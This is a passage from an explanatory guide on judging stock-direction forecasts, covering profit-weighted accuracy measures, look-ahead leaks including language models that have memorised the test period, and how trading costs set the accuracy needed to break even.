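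A trend follower does the opposite, buying after a rise (or selling short after a fall) and holding the position until the trend reverses. Suppose the trader buys, then sells once the gain has fallen 5 percentage points below its peak. The profit is the peak gain minus 5 percentage points. If the price moves without jumps and has no tendency to rise or fall, the peak gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 percent. It exceeds 5 percent, so the trade makes money, with probability 1/*e*, or 36.8 percent. Winning trades earn 5 percent on average and losing trades lose 2.9 percent, which makes the overall average zero.

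If the price drifts in the trader's favour by 0.02 percent a day, with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, the trader wins on 40.5 percent of trades and earns an average of 0.54 percent per trade before costs. The option seller at 25 percent volatility, by contrast, loses money despite being right in almost eight months in ten.

Simple trend rules have a mixed record. In *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, Brou and Luger (2026) tested rules that hold the S&P 500 for the next month if it has done well over the past 3, 6 or 12 months and otherwise hold a riskless asset. They charged 10 basis points for each switch. From May 1981 to December 2021, the 12-month rule turned one dollar into 100.21 dollars, while holding the index produced 104.63. The 12-month rule's monthly Sharpe ratio was slightly better, at 0.20 against 0.17 for the index. The 3-month and 6-month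 rules both ended below 50 dollars.

### What should a model predict?

If the sizes of gains and losses matter this much, a model that predicts only direction may seem to have the wrong target. The alternative is to predict the return itself and trade on the sign of the prediction. Researchers have debated this choice since at least the early 1990s.

In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) tried to explain why firms pay for professional forecasts when the usual error measures often rate a naive model about as highly. They suggested that those measures may have little to do with how much money a forecast makes. They calculated the profits from trading on forecasts of the Treasury bill rate and compared those profits with the error measures. The relationship was very weak. According to Dorfman and McIntosh, it was not significant for the root-mean-squared error and often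 had the wrong sign, meaning that forecasts with larger errors earned more. Directional accuracy, however, was significantly correlated with profit.

The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives a teaching example in which the forecast with smaller errors loses money. A variable rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster predicts a fall of 0.5 each time and misses by 1. Another predicts a rise of 100.5 and misses by 100. The first forecaster's errors are much smaller, but a trader who follows the first loses money every period, while one who follows the second always makes a profit.

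Later work mostly agrees with Leitch and Tanner. In *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, Moosa and Vaz (2015) used three models on 45 currency pairs and found that profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the forecast errors. They also point out that a correct direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. One reason is the difference in interest rates between currencies. A trader who borrows at 1 percent to hold a currency that pays 6 percent makes about 3 percent even if the currency falls by 2 percent.

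Dorfman and McIntosh compared ways of choosing among quarterly hog price forecasts from a structural economic model, a time-series model and a panel of university experts. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, they traded one contract on the forecast from whichever source had done best over the previous four quarters. Choosing the source by squared error earned an average of 341 dollars a quarter, and choosing it by past profit earned 669. Choosing it by certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum a trader would accept in place of the risky profits, earned between 669 and 911, depending on how much the trader was assumed to dislike risk. But the quarterly profits had a standard deviation of at least 2,000 dollars, which gives each 64-quarter average a standard error of at least 250 dollars, so the ranking supports Leitch and Tanner only weakly.

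These studies compare direction with error measures that ignore the sign, and direction wins. None of them shows that direction is sufficient by itself.

*Direction is More Important than Speed*, by Cheng, Shang and Zhao, argues for predicting the direction of returns. Quantpedia discusses it in *Is Machine Learning Better in Prediction of Direction or Value?* Cheng, Shang and Zhao gave pairs of models the same 26 predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates and past volatility. One model in each pair predicted the amount of the stock market's return above the riskless rate, and the other predicted only its sign. The sign models were more accurate in almost every pair. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were 61.31 percent accurate when predicting the sign and 58.78 percent when predicting the amount. For simple regressions, the figures were 54.91 and 52.08 percent.

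Most of the improvement came from predicting falls. A model that minimises squared errors on noisy returns tends to forecast close to the long-run average, which is positive, so it rarely predicts a fall. The lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, had an F-score (a measure that is low when a model misses most cases of one kind) of 1.45 when it predicted amounts and 37.80 when it predicted signs. Strategies based on direction also gave investors more, after allowing for risk, in nearly all the pairs, and blending the two kinds did no better than direction alone. But the best sign model quoted was less than two percentage points more accurate than always predicting "up", which would have been right 59.6 percent of the time between 1968 and 2002.

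Brou and Luger make the case for predicting the sign and the size together. Like Zhang, they split a return into its sign and its size, or magnitude, and they forecast the magnitude first. They then estimate the probability of a rise given both the predictors and the magnitude, so that a large move can have a different chance of being a rise than a small one. The expected return is

expected return = 2*ξ* − *ψ*

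where *ψ* is the expected magnitude and *ξ* is the part of it that comes from rises. For the first section's asset, with its 70 percent chance of rising 1 percent and 30 percent chance of falling 3 percent, *ψ* is 1.6 and *ξ* is 0.7, so the formula gives 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2 percent, the same average return as before. This is the earlier profit formula applied to a single long position, with *q* = *ξ*/*ψ*.

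An ordinary linear regression can miss much of what determines a return. In one invented example, the return's sign depends on one variable and its size on another, and the two variables together determine the return completely. A linear regression still gives the size variable a weight of zero and leaves about 60 percent of the variation unexplained. Real data are much less tidy but show traces of the same pattern. The short-term interest rate has a correlation of −0.143 with the sign of next month's return and only −0.097 with the return itself, whereas the gap between the yields of risky and safer corporate bonds is mostly related to the return's size.

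The main test used forecasts of S&P 500 returns for 487 months, with the models re-estimated every month on the previous 400. An investor held the index when the forecast was positive and the riskless asset otherwise. With three predictors, one dollar grew to 181.68 dollars by the end of 2021 after switching costs, compared with 112.79 for a linear regression and 104.63 for holding the index. That is a return of about 13.7 percent a year, against 12.1 for the index. The monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.21 against 0.17, a difference significant at the 5 percent level. The advantage was smaller with four to six predictors, so some of the gain may reflect a lucky choice of the number of predictors. An older method, which links separate models of sign and magnitude through a joint distribution, did nearly as well, ending with 165.23 dollars in three of its versions.

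The two papers disagree less than their titles might suggest. Brou and Luger chose their predictors by how well the forecasts separated rises from falls, and found that choosing them by squared error worked worse, much as Cheng, Shang and Zhao would expect. But Brou and Luger compared their joint model with forecasts of the return, not with a pure direction classifier, and Cheng, Shang and Zhao compared direction forecasts with plain value forecasts, not with a joint model. No one has yet compared the two approaches on the same data.

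### Measures that count the size of each move

Whatever a model predicts, its user can test it with the sizes included. Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, adapted the Pesaran-Timmermann test in this way. Their excess predictability statistic is

*EP* = (*R* − *m* × *r*) / √((1 − *m*²)*s*² / *n*)

Here *R* is the average return of a trader who goes long on every "up" and short on every "down", *m* is the trader's average position (between −1 and +1), *r* and *s*² are the average and variance of the asset's returns, and *n* is the number of periods. A random guesser with the same mix of long and short positions would earn *m* × *r* on average, so being long in a rising market does not by itself raise *EP*. For a model without skill, *EP* roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples.

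For the ten trades, *R* is −0.2 percent, *m* is 0.4, *r* is zero and *s*² is 3.4, so *EP* is −0.37. The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic for the same trades is +1.19. Ten trades are far too few for either figure to be significant. The signs differ because the trader was right more often than a guesser but earned less. Anatolyev and Gerko report that their test detects real predictability more often than the Pesaran-Timmermann test and gives false positives about equally often.

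*A Simple Out-of-Sample Test of Predictability against the Random Walk Benchmark* drops the *m* × *r* term, which should be zero if prices follow a random walk without drift, and reports better performance in simulations. The term is worth keeping for a share index, which drifts upwards. Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, designed another test for cases where missing an extreme event is especially damaging. Survey forecasts of the euro against the dollar showed some accuracy and profit under the new tests but did not beat a simple time-series model. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2009), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, also score directional forecasts by the size of the moves they predict correctly.

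Most classifiers produce a score, such as a probability, and the user picks a threshold above which the score means "up". All the measures so far depend on that threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold. For each one, it plots the share of rises that the classifier predicted correctly against the share of falls that it wrongly predicted as rises. Lowering the threshold correctly predicts more rises but also wrongly predicts more. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen rise had a higher score than a randomly chosen fall. It is 0.5 for a classifier whose scores are uninformative and 1 for a perfect one.

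Jordà and Taylor weight the curve by returns. They replace the share of rises predicted correctly with the share of total upward movement that the long positions caught, and they do the same for falls and short positions. In the ten-trade record, the trader predicted 5 of the 6 rises and 2 of the 4 falls, or 83.3 and 50 percent. These add up to 133.3 percent, above the 100 percent expected from guessing. Measured by movement, the long positions caught 5 of the 8 points of rises and the short positions caught 2 of the 8 points of falls, or 62.5 and 25 percent. These add up to 87.5 percent, which is worse than guessing.

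They then forecast the monthly return of the S&P 500 above the Treasury bill rate from one predictor at a time. These are three of their results for 1970 to 2008, on data not used to fit the forecasts:

| Predictor | AUC | Return-weighted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 0.554 | 0.507 |
| Return on long-term government bonds | 0.493 | 0.554 |
| Cross-sectional premium | 0.580 | 0.575 |

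The standard errors are just under 0.03. The Treasury bill rate helped to predict the direction of returns, but not when returns were weighted by size, and the bond return helped only when they were weighted. Only the cross-sectional premium, which compares the valuations of shares that move a lot with the market and shares that move little, passed both tests, and its data end in 2002. Going long or short on its forecasts would have earned 3.3 percent a year above the riskless rate before costs, with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.20. Jordà and Taylor say that not everyone would call this economically significant.

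### Choosing the trading threshold

A trader who has a probability still has to decide when it is high enough to act on. The usual classifier predicts "up" above 50 percent, a cut-off that treats both kinds of mistake as equally expensive. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* treats such choices as a decision problem with two possible states and two possible actions, and the answer follows from the payoffs. Let *W* now be the average gain on a long position if the price rises, and *L* the average loss if it falls. A long position is worth taking if its expected profit is positive, which means

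probability of a rise > *L* / (*W* + *L*)

Below that level, a short position has a positive expected profit before costs. This applies the break-even formula to one forecast instead of a whole record.

Suppose that an index rises 3 percent in an average rising month and falls 4 percent in an average falling one. Buying the index is then profitable on average only when the chance of a rise is above 4/7, or 57.1 percent. A model correctly estimates this chance at 65 percent in half of the months and 55 percent in the other half. With the usual cut-off of 50 percent, it predicts "up" every month, and a trader who follows it is right 60 percent of the time and earns an average of 0.20 percent a month. With a cut-off of 57.1 percent, the trader goes short in the 55 percent months. Accuracy falls to 55 percent, but the average profit rises to 0.35 percent a month.

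The calculation needs accurate probabilities, meaning that the price rises in about 65 of every 100 months to which the model gives a 65 percent chance of a rise. It also needs a good estimate of *L*, which is hard to get because a few large falls can make up much of the average. If the average fall were 3 percent, the right threshold would be 50 percent, and the short positions in the 55 percent months would lose 0.30 percent a month on average.

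## Whether the predicted move can still be traded

A trader earns only the tradable return, which is the part of a move that comes after the order goes through. If most of a rise has already happened by then, a correct prediction is worth little. In other studies, the accuracy itself is wrong because information from after the forecast date got into the inputs, the labels or the text used to train the model. Either problem can produce an accuracy near 70 percent on prices that nobody can predict.

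### A move that is already over

Share prices change while the exchange is closed. The return from one day's close to the next is roughly the sum of an overnight move, from the close to the next morning's open, and a daytime move, from the open to the close:

*R* = *N* + *D*

Suppose that *N* and *D* are independent, that both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, and that *N* accounts for a third of the variance of *R*. Everyone can see *N* once the market opens. Take a forecaster who waits for the open and then predicts that *R* will have the same sign as *N*. If the variance of *R* is 1, the covariance of *N* with *R* is the variance of *N*, or 1/3, so

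correlation of *N* and *R* = (1/3) / √(1/3) = 0.577

Two normal variables with averages of zero and a correlation of *ρ* have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. With *ρ* = 0.577, this probability is 0.5 + 0.196, so the forecaster is right 69.6 percent of the time.

A trader can't make money from this forecast, because they can't trade on it before the open. From then on they earn only *D*, which is independent of *N* and averages zero. Measured from the open, the forecast is right half of the time.

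The accuracy depends only on the share of the variance that falls overnight. It is 60.2 percent if that share is a tenth and 75 percent if the share is a half. Keeping only the most confident forecasts raises the accuracy further. If *R* has a standard deviation of 1 percent and the price has risen 1 percent overnight, the chance that the day ends above the previous close is 89 percent, but the chance of a rise from the open is still 50 percent.

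A backtest that uses close-to-close returns hides this problem because it includes *N* in the trader's profit. With the same 1 percent standard deviation, the simulated profit is 0.46 percent a day, with a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 8, but the real profit before costs is zero.

### The 71 percent benchmark

Chen's test on an S&P 500 fund, where a logistic regression reached 71.09 percent accuracy, has this structure. The inputs are the opening and closing prices of the two previous days and the opening price of the day itself. The label is whether the day's close is above the previous day's close. The inputs therefore include both ends of the overnight move, which is part of the move the label measures. In the simple calculation above, an overnight share of 38 percent would be enough to give 71.09 percent accuracy with no ability to predict moves after the open.

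That doesn't prove that the model lacks this ability. Overnight and daytime moves may be related in real markets, and the model may have learned a link between them. Accuracy on the move from the open to the close would settle the question, but Chen does not report it.

Chen's forecasts of daily highs and lows show the same effect more plainly. Chen predicted whether the day's high would be above the previous day's high, and did the same for the low. Logistic regression was right 81.10 percent of the time on highs and 80.10 percent on lows. When the fund opens above the previous day's high, the answer for the high is known before the model makes its forecast, because the day's high can't be lower than its opening price. Chen warns against treating these forecasts as tradable signals.

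The backtest in Chen's appendix uses the signals of a different model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and was right 58.45 percent of the time. The strategy holds the fund when the model predicts a rise and otherwise holds cash. Over the last 800 trading days of the data, which end in March 2024, it returned 239.36 percent before costs and 86.36 percent after costs of 20 basis points per trade, compared with 34.63 percent for holding the fund throughout. The strategy's Sharpe ratio before costs was 3.46.

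Chen leaves these figures out of the main results because the forecast uses the day's opening price, while the evaluation counts the change from the previous close. To earn that whole change, a trader would have to buy at that close, many hours before the forecast existed. Chen adds that a realistic study would also need to model the timing of orders and their effect on the price, and does not claim that the strategy could be traded.

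### News headlines and the first reaction

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, separate the two parts of the move. In the October 2025 version, they gave GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good or bad news for the company's share price in the short term. The headlines run from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended in September 2021. Each day they formed a portfolio long the shares with good news and short those with bad news.

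For overnight news, the initial reaction runs from the previous close to the next open. The portfolio gained on 93.3 percent of days, by an average of 3.06 percent. For news during trading hours, the initial reaction runs from the previous close to 15 minutes after the release, and the portfolio gained on 88.8 percent of days, by an average of 4.44 percent. These hit rates are the share of days on which the whole portfolio made money, not the accuracy of predictions for single headlines. Errors on individual shares partly cancel within a portfolio, which raises the daily rate.

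Nobody who first learns of the news from the headline could earn these returns, because the measurement starts before the headline appears. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the reaction non-tradable and use it to check whether GPT-4 understands the news. What a trader could earn is the drift, the further move in the same direction after the market has reacted:

| | Overnight news | Daytime news |
|---|---|---|
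| **Days with a gain, initial reaction** | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| **Average initial reaction** | 3.06% | 4.44% |
| **Days with a gain, later drift** | 58% | 55% |
| **Average drift per day, before costs** | 0.34% | 0.50% |

In both columns the drift is about a tenth of the total move, though it varies by type of news. GPT-4 matched the market's reaction best on earnings reports, where shares first moved an average of 3.37 percent in the direction it had indicated. The drift afterwards was close to zero, which left a trader almost nothing to earn. On share dealings by company insiders, the first move was only 0.71 percent, but another 0.26 percent followed.

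A model can also predict the initial reaction to news well but fail to predict the drift. FinBERT, a smaller language model trained on financial text, had a 90 percent hit rate on the initial reaction to overnight news but 48 percent on the drift, and its portfolio lost money on average. It gave a direction for only a quarter of the headlines, so the comparison with GPT-4 is loose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a 93 percent hit rate on the initial reaction, but GPT-4 was much more useful to a trader, with a Sharpe ratio on the drift of 2.97, compared with 1.66 for GPT-3.5.

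The 0.34 percent is still large for a daily return, and with no costs it would have compounded to about 700 percent over the period. But the portfolio changes almost completely every day, with a turnover of about 190 percent. Lopez-Lira and Tang recalculated the total return with a fixed charge for each round trip, meaning a purchase and the later sale:

| Cost per round trip | Total return, October 2021 to May 2024 |
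|---|---|
| None | About 700% |
| 5 basis points | Over 300% |
| 10 basis points | Over 100% |
| 20 basis points | Unprofitable |

With daily turnover of 1.9 times the portfolio, a charge of 20 basis points takes 0.38 percent a day, which is more than the drift. The break-even charge is about 18 basis points. Much of the drift also comes from small companies, which are usually more expensive to trade. The return before costs fell to a little over 300 percent without shares priced at 5 dollars or less and companies that would rank in the bottom fifth by size on the New York Stock Exchange.

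The returns also shrank. The yearly Sharpe ratio before costs was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. If the portfolio's volatility stayed constant, the 2024 figure corresponds to a drift of about 0.14 percent a day and a break-even charge of about 7 basis points. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' growing use of language models made prices adjust faster, but they call their evidence only suggestive.

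### Shuffled days

A forecast can be correct even if the move is over before anyone can trade on it. Testing a model with information from the future is a different problem, because it produces a score that the model could never repeat in use.

Shuffling the days before dividing them into training and test sets is the best-known way to leak test-set information into training. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a share will be higher in 20 trading days, and the price is an unpredictable random walk. Tuesday's label covers 20 daily moves, and Wednesday's covers 19 of the same moves. The two returns have a correlation of 0.95, so by the arcsine formula they have the same sign 89.9 percent of the time.

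If a researcher randomly assigns 80 percent of days to the training set, 96 percent of test days have at least one adjacent day in it. Many inputs, such as the average price over the past 200 days, hardly change from one day to the next, so a flexible model can match each test day to an adjacent training day and copy its label. The model will be right almost 90 percent of the time, but when it trains only on earlier years, its accuracy drops to 50 percent.

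Shuffling days between the training and test sets can leak test labels into training, even though one-day labels don't overlap. In a data set like Chen's, the inputs for Wednesday include Tuesday's close, which decides Tuesday's label. Chen avoided this by training only on days before each test day. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) still lists splits that ignore time order among the common faults in studies of this kind.

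### Labels that drop small moves

Dropping small moves from the training data does no harm, but dropping them from the test data, as the first section noted, means that accuracy is measured only on days that traders can't identify in advance. How much this raises the accuracy depends on the forecast. The forecaster who follows the overnight move is right 69.6 percent of the time. If the test drops every day on which the close-to-close return was smaller than half a standard deviation, 38 percent of the days disappear and the accuracy on the rest is 77.5 percent. The forecasts are the same, and trading on them from the open still makes no profit. For a weaker forecaster, whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the return, the same filter raises accuracy only from 53.2 to 54.6 percent.

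A trader can legitimately filter days by the size of the predicted move, since the prediction is known in advance. Chen's XGBoost model was right on 72.7 percent of the 154 days when it predicted a move of at least 1 percent, and on 90 percent of the 20 days when it predicted at least 2 percent. However, 20 days are too few to rely on, and both percentages still include the overnight move.

### Smoothing with later prices

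Many researchers smooth daily prices before training a model because the prices are noisy. This is a problem when the smoothed price for a day depends on the prices of later days. For example, a centred three-day average replaces each price with the mean of the prices on the day before, the day itself and the day after.

Suppose again that the price is a random walk. The smoothed price for Tuesday contains Wednesday's price. The change in the smoothed price from Monday to Tuesday works out as

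(Monday's move + Tuesday's move + Wednesday's move) / 3

A model that receives smoothed prices up to Tuesday can therefore predict that Wednesday's real move will have the same direction as the latest smoothed change. The two have a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.577, as in the overnight example, so the model is right 69.6 percent of the time. In live trading it would be right half of the time, because Tuesday's smoothed price cannot be calculated on Tuesday evening.

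Smoothing the labels causes a similar problem even when the inputs are clean. The smoothed change from Tuesday to Wednesday is an average of three real daily moves, including Tuesday's. A forecaster who predicts that the smoothed price will move in the same direction as Tuesday's real move is therefore also right 69.6 percent of the time. This forecast uses no future data, but a trader can't buy or sell at a smoothed price.

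Sitaula and Opitz identify three practices that inflate results in studies that forecast share prices with deep learning: smoothing the test prices, leaving out the naive forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's, and reporting only the best of many training runs. They write that any one of these can change the reported error by a factor of ten for a target like a daily index close, and that all three together can make a model no better than the naive forecast appear to cut its error by 30 to 40 percent. These figures measure the size of errors in price forecasts, not accuracy on direction.

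### An accuracy of 70.51 percent on the German index

*WaVeFuse* (Bohra and Vijay, 2026) forecasts the next day's close of four share indices with a neural network that takes smoothed prices as inputs. It reports a directional accuracy of 70.51 percent over 365 test days on the DAX, the main German index. The smoothing method, wavelet denoising, splits a price series into slow and fast components, shrinks the fast ones and recombines them. Each day's smoothed price therefore depends on prices from both before and after that day.

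Bohra and Vijay write that this smoothing step uses all the days in a training period at once. The smoothed training prices therefore contain information from later prices, as do the validation prices, which the method smooths separately. They argue that this causes no look-ahead because the test period stays out of the training data. Keeping it out rules out one leak, but it doesn't show how the model's inputs were smoothed during the test. If the filter smoothed all the test prices together, the inputs to each forecast would have contained traces of the next day's price, as in the three-day example. If each forecast used a series that ended on its own date, there would be no such leak.

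When Bohra and Vijay removed the smoothing, the average error rose by 18.8 percent, more than when they removed any other component. They take this as evidence that the smoothing removes noise, but a leak would produce the same pattern.

They also ran a backtest with a cost of 10 basis points per trade. The strategy bought the DAX whenever the forecast for tomorrow's close was above today's close, and otherwise held cash:

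| | Strategy on the DAX | Holding the DAX |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly return** | 13.3% | 10.2% |
| **Yearly volatility** | 5.4% | 15.8% |
| **Largest fall from a peak** | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| **Share of days in the market with a gain** | 46.6% | |

The strategy made money even though it gained on fewer than half of the days it held the index. Its profit factor was 1.62, so by the formula in the previous section, its average gain must have been about 1.9 times its average loss.

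Bohra and Vijay attribute the gap between 70.51 and 46.6 percent to moves that the model predicted correctly but that were too small to cover the cost of trading. That can explain only part of the gap, because the strategy incurs costs only when it changes position and a day counts as a gain if the return is above 0.01 percent.

Their two measures also define the predicted direction differently. The accuracy measure compares the forecast for tomorrow with yesterday's forecast for today, while the trading rule compares it with today's actual price. Suppose the index closes at 100 today, the model had forecast 103 for today, and it now forecasts 102 for tomorrow. The accuracy measure counts this as a prediction of a fall, but the trader buys.

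The low volatility suggests that the days differ too. A strategy that holds an index on half of all days has about 70 percent of the index's volatility, which here would be 11 percent. A volatility of 5.4 percent fits a strategy that was in the market on only about one day in eight, unless it chose unusually calm days. If it was in the market that rarely, the 70.51 percent, which covers the whole test, could be quite different from the figure for the few days on which the strategy held a position.

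Bohra and Vijay's trading rule needs the day's closing price, and their backtest assumes it can buy at that same price. They list perfect execution at the close among the study's limitations, along with the single test period. They also say that the Sharpe ratios, which average 3.69 over the four indices, should not be projected to live trading over several years.

### Language models that have memorised the test period

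Future information can leak into a language model's backtest even when the researcher splits the data correctly. If the model's training text runs to 2025, it probably covers the large price moves of 2023, so a test on headlines from 2023 measures the model's recall of those moves as well as its ability to interpret the headlines.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this bias by asking a model to recall which way a share moved. The recalled direction alone predicted the next day's return. A one-unit increase in the recall signal, roughly the difference between no view and complete confidence in a rise, went with a return 0.26 percentage points higher. The signal predicted returns when the model gave a direction, but had almost no predictive power when it abstained.

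Memorization doesn't fully explain how well language models predict returns from headlines. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained models only on text from before a fixed date and tested them on 61,290 daily sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024. A one-standard-deviation rise in these models' signal was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher, compared with 29.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model whose training text overlaps the test period.

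Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided the problem by using only headlines from after GPT-4's training data end. They also found that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 in the later part of the sample, which would be unexpected if its advantage came from remembering the earlier part. Using only headlines from after the cutoff leaves a shorter test period with each new model, because its cutoff is later. Developers also rarely disclose their training data in enough detail for anyone to check the cutoff. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the researchers hid the companies' identities, measured how often a model could still guess them, and preregistered a test on news published after the models' release.

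In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun, hid identities on a larger scale. They built a simulated market from the 300 shares in the main Chinese index, the CSI 300, and replaced the share codes and dates with aliases but left the price data unchanged. To check the disguise, they asked ten leading language models to identify the shares and dates. The best model had the right share among its five guesses 10.2 percent of the time, and no model got both the share and the approximate date right more than 1.5 percent of the time.

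They studied the effect of the disguise most closely on one model, Step-3.5-Flash. In one test it received only a list of share codes and the state of its account, with no prices. It traded when given real codes, losing 0.16 percent, but kept everything in cash when given aliases. When it did have prices, the disguise changed the reasons it gave. With real codes it described the distiller Kweichow Moutai as "liquor leader", and justified buying a different company's shares by citing their jump on 18 October, a date it could not have learned from the price data. With aliases it referred only to recent returns, volatility and losses.

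The returns hardly changed. When the model could look up market data freely, its median return over ten short periods was −2.11 percent with real codes and −1.83 percent with aliases. Memory clearly influenced what the model bought, but in this test it did not produce a profit. Zhu and colleagues ran the full comparison on this model only.

In a simulation, ten leading models traded on the disguised data for January 2024 to April 2026. Each order was filled at the next day's opening price, so the models could profit only from price moves after their decisions. Fees were 5 basis points on purchases and 15 on sales. Five of the ten models beat the index, which returned 36.92 percent. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, returned 85.29 percent, and the worst, Kimi-K2.6, lost 24.23 percent.

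Zhu and colleagues divided each day's return into three parts. One came from the general movement of the shares, and another from leaning towards shares with certain traits, such as strong recent gains or high volatility. The rest came from choosing particular shares, and this part was negative for nine of the ten models, ranging overall from −77.8 percent for Kimi-K2.6 to +0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return in the test, but its choice of shares contributed −0.7 percent, so its return came entirely from the general movement and the traits. Both did well in this period, and a trader could have had much the same exposure without a language model.

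## Trading costs and break-even accuracy

A trader pays to open a position and pays again to close it. These costs reduce the gain on every right prediction and add to the loss on every wrong one, so if gains and losses are the same size before costs, a trader who is right 50 percent of the time loses money. The accuracy needed to break even rises as costs grow relative to the price moves.

### What a trade costs

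Fees are the most visible cost. Brokers charge commissions, exchanges charge for matching orders, and some countries tax share purchases.

An exchange lists the waiting offers to buy and sell each share in an order book. The highest price a waiting buyer offers is the best bid, and the lowest price a waiting seller will accept is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, a trading cost that does not appear on a bill. In an example from *Universal features of price formation in financial markets* (Sirignano and Cont, 2018), buyers are waiting for 1,000 shares at 79.99 dollars and sellers are offering 1,100 at 80.00. Buying a share and immediately selling it at these prices loses one cent, or 1.25 basis points. An order that trades at once is called a market order, while a limit order names a price and waits in the book until someone accepts it.

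In *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting* (2024; *Quantitative Finance*, 2025), Briola, Bartolucci and Aste measured the spreads of 15 large companies on Nasdaq. In 2019 the average spread was 1.05 cents for Bank of America, whose shares cost about $29, and 55 cents for Alphabet, whose shares cost almost $1,200. Relative to price, these spreads were 3.6 and 4.6 basis points, while Apple's was only 0.9.

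Large orders also move the price, which traders call market impact. In the example book, sellers offer 400 more shares at 80.01, none at 80.02 and 200 at 80.03. Someone who buys 1,700 shares at once uses up all of these offers and pays 80.006 on average. Big investors therefore spread their orders over hours or days, but steady buying still pushes the price up. A common rule of thumb is the square-root rule:

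impact = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q* / *V*)

where *σ* is the share's daily volatility, *Q* the size of the order, *V* the volume that the market trades in a day and *Y* a constant close to 1. If volatility is 2 percent a day, an order for 1 percent of the daily volume moves the price by about 0.2 percent, and an order four times as large moves it by about 0.4 percent. The early parts of the order trade before most of the impact has built up, so the average price paid includes about two-thirds of the full impact.

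A short seller also pays a fee to borrow the shares. The fee is usually a small fraction of a percent a year for large companies but can reach tens of percent for shares that few owners will lend. A fee of 30 percent a year is about 8 basis points a day. The lender can also ask for the shares back, which may force the short seller to close the position early.

The last cost is the delay covered in the previous section, which matters most at short horizons. Briola and colleagues measure time in updates to the order book. For Apple, ten updates took less than a second 92 percent of the time, so a trader who needs a second to react to a forecast ten updates ahead will usually act after the forecast period has ended.

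### Break-even accuracy with costs

Suppose that right and wrong predictions meet moves of the same average size, *m*, and that a round trip costs *c*. Both are percentages of the stake. With accuracy *p*, the average profit per trade is

*pm* − (1 − *p*)*m* − *c* = *m*(2*p* − 1) − *c*

Setting this to zero gives

break-even accuracy = 1/2 + *c* / (2*m*)

If a round trip costs 10 basis points and the average move is 0.8 percent, the trader has to be right 56.3 percent of the time to break even. If the average move is 3.5 percent, 51.4 percent is enough.

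Moves grow roughly with the square root of the horizon, while the cost of a round trip stays the same. For a share with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent and normally distributed moves, the formula gives:

| Horizon | Average move | Break-even at 2 basis points | Break-even at 10 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0.04% | 74.7% | Above 100% |
| One hour | 0.31% | 53.2% | 65.9% |
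| One day | 0.80% | 51.3% | 56.3% |
| One month | 3.7% | 50.3% | 51.4% |

An accuracy of 70 percent would be very profitable at a one-day horizon but unprofitable at one minute, even for a trader who pays only 2 basis points in costs. The break-even accuracies for one month are low, but a trader who only reaches them makes no profit, and one who exceeds them still has to earn more than holding the share would.

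When gains and losses differ in size, costs enter the earlier formula in the same way:

break-even accuracy = (*L* + *c*) / (*W* + *L*)

For the ten trades in the first section, a cost of 0.1 percent per trade raises the break-even accuracy from 75 to 77.5 percent. A cost of *c* per trade raises the break-even level of return-weighted accuracy from 1/2 to 1/2 + *c*/(2*M*), where *M* is the average size of all moves.

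The formulas assume that the trader closes every position at the end of the period. A trader who keeps a position until the prediction changes pays less. If the prediction changes in a share *f* of periods, the cost per period is *f* × *c*, and the break-even accuracy falls to 1/2 + *fc*/(2*m*). With a cost of 10 basis points and an average daily move of 0.8 percent, a classifier whose prediction changes every other day needs 53.1 percent accuracy to break even, and one whose prediction changes every tenth day needs 50.6 percent.

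Because of market impact, the break-even accuracy depends on who is trading. Suppose that spread and fees cost 4 basis points per round trip for the share with a volatility of 2 percent a day, which moves 1.6 percent on an average day. Suppose also that the impact of the purchase has faded by the time of the sale.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Cost per round trip | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
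| 0.01% | 7 basis points | 52.1% |
| 1% | 31 basis points | 59.6% |
| 4% | 57 basis points | 67.9% |

A forecast with 58 percent accuracy would make money for a private investor but lose money for a fund that trades 1 percent of the daily volume.

### A one-cent spread and a one-cent move

At the shortest horizons, the spread can be as large as the price move. In the example book, the best bid is 79.99, the best ask is 80.00 and the mid-price is 79.995. A classifier predicts that the mid-price will rise by one cent, and a trader buys one share at 80.00. If the prediction is right, both quotes rise by a cent and the trader sells at the new bid of 80.00, making no profit. If the price falls by a cent instead, the new bid is 79.98 and the trader loses two cents.

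With 70 percent accuracy, the average result is

0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.6 cents per share

When *c* and *m* are both one cent, the break-even accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2, or 100 percent, so a trader who is always right would only break even before fees.

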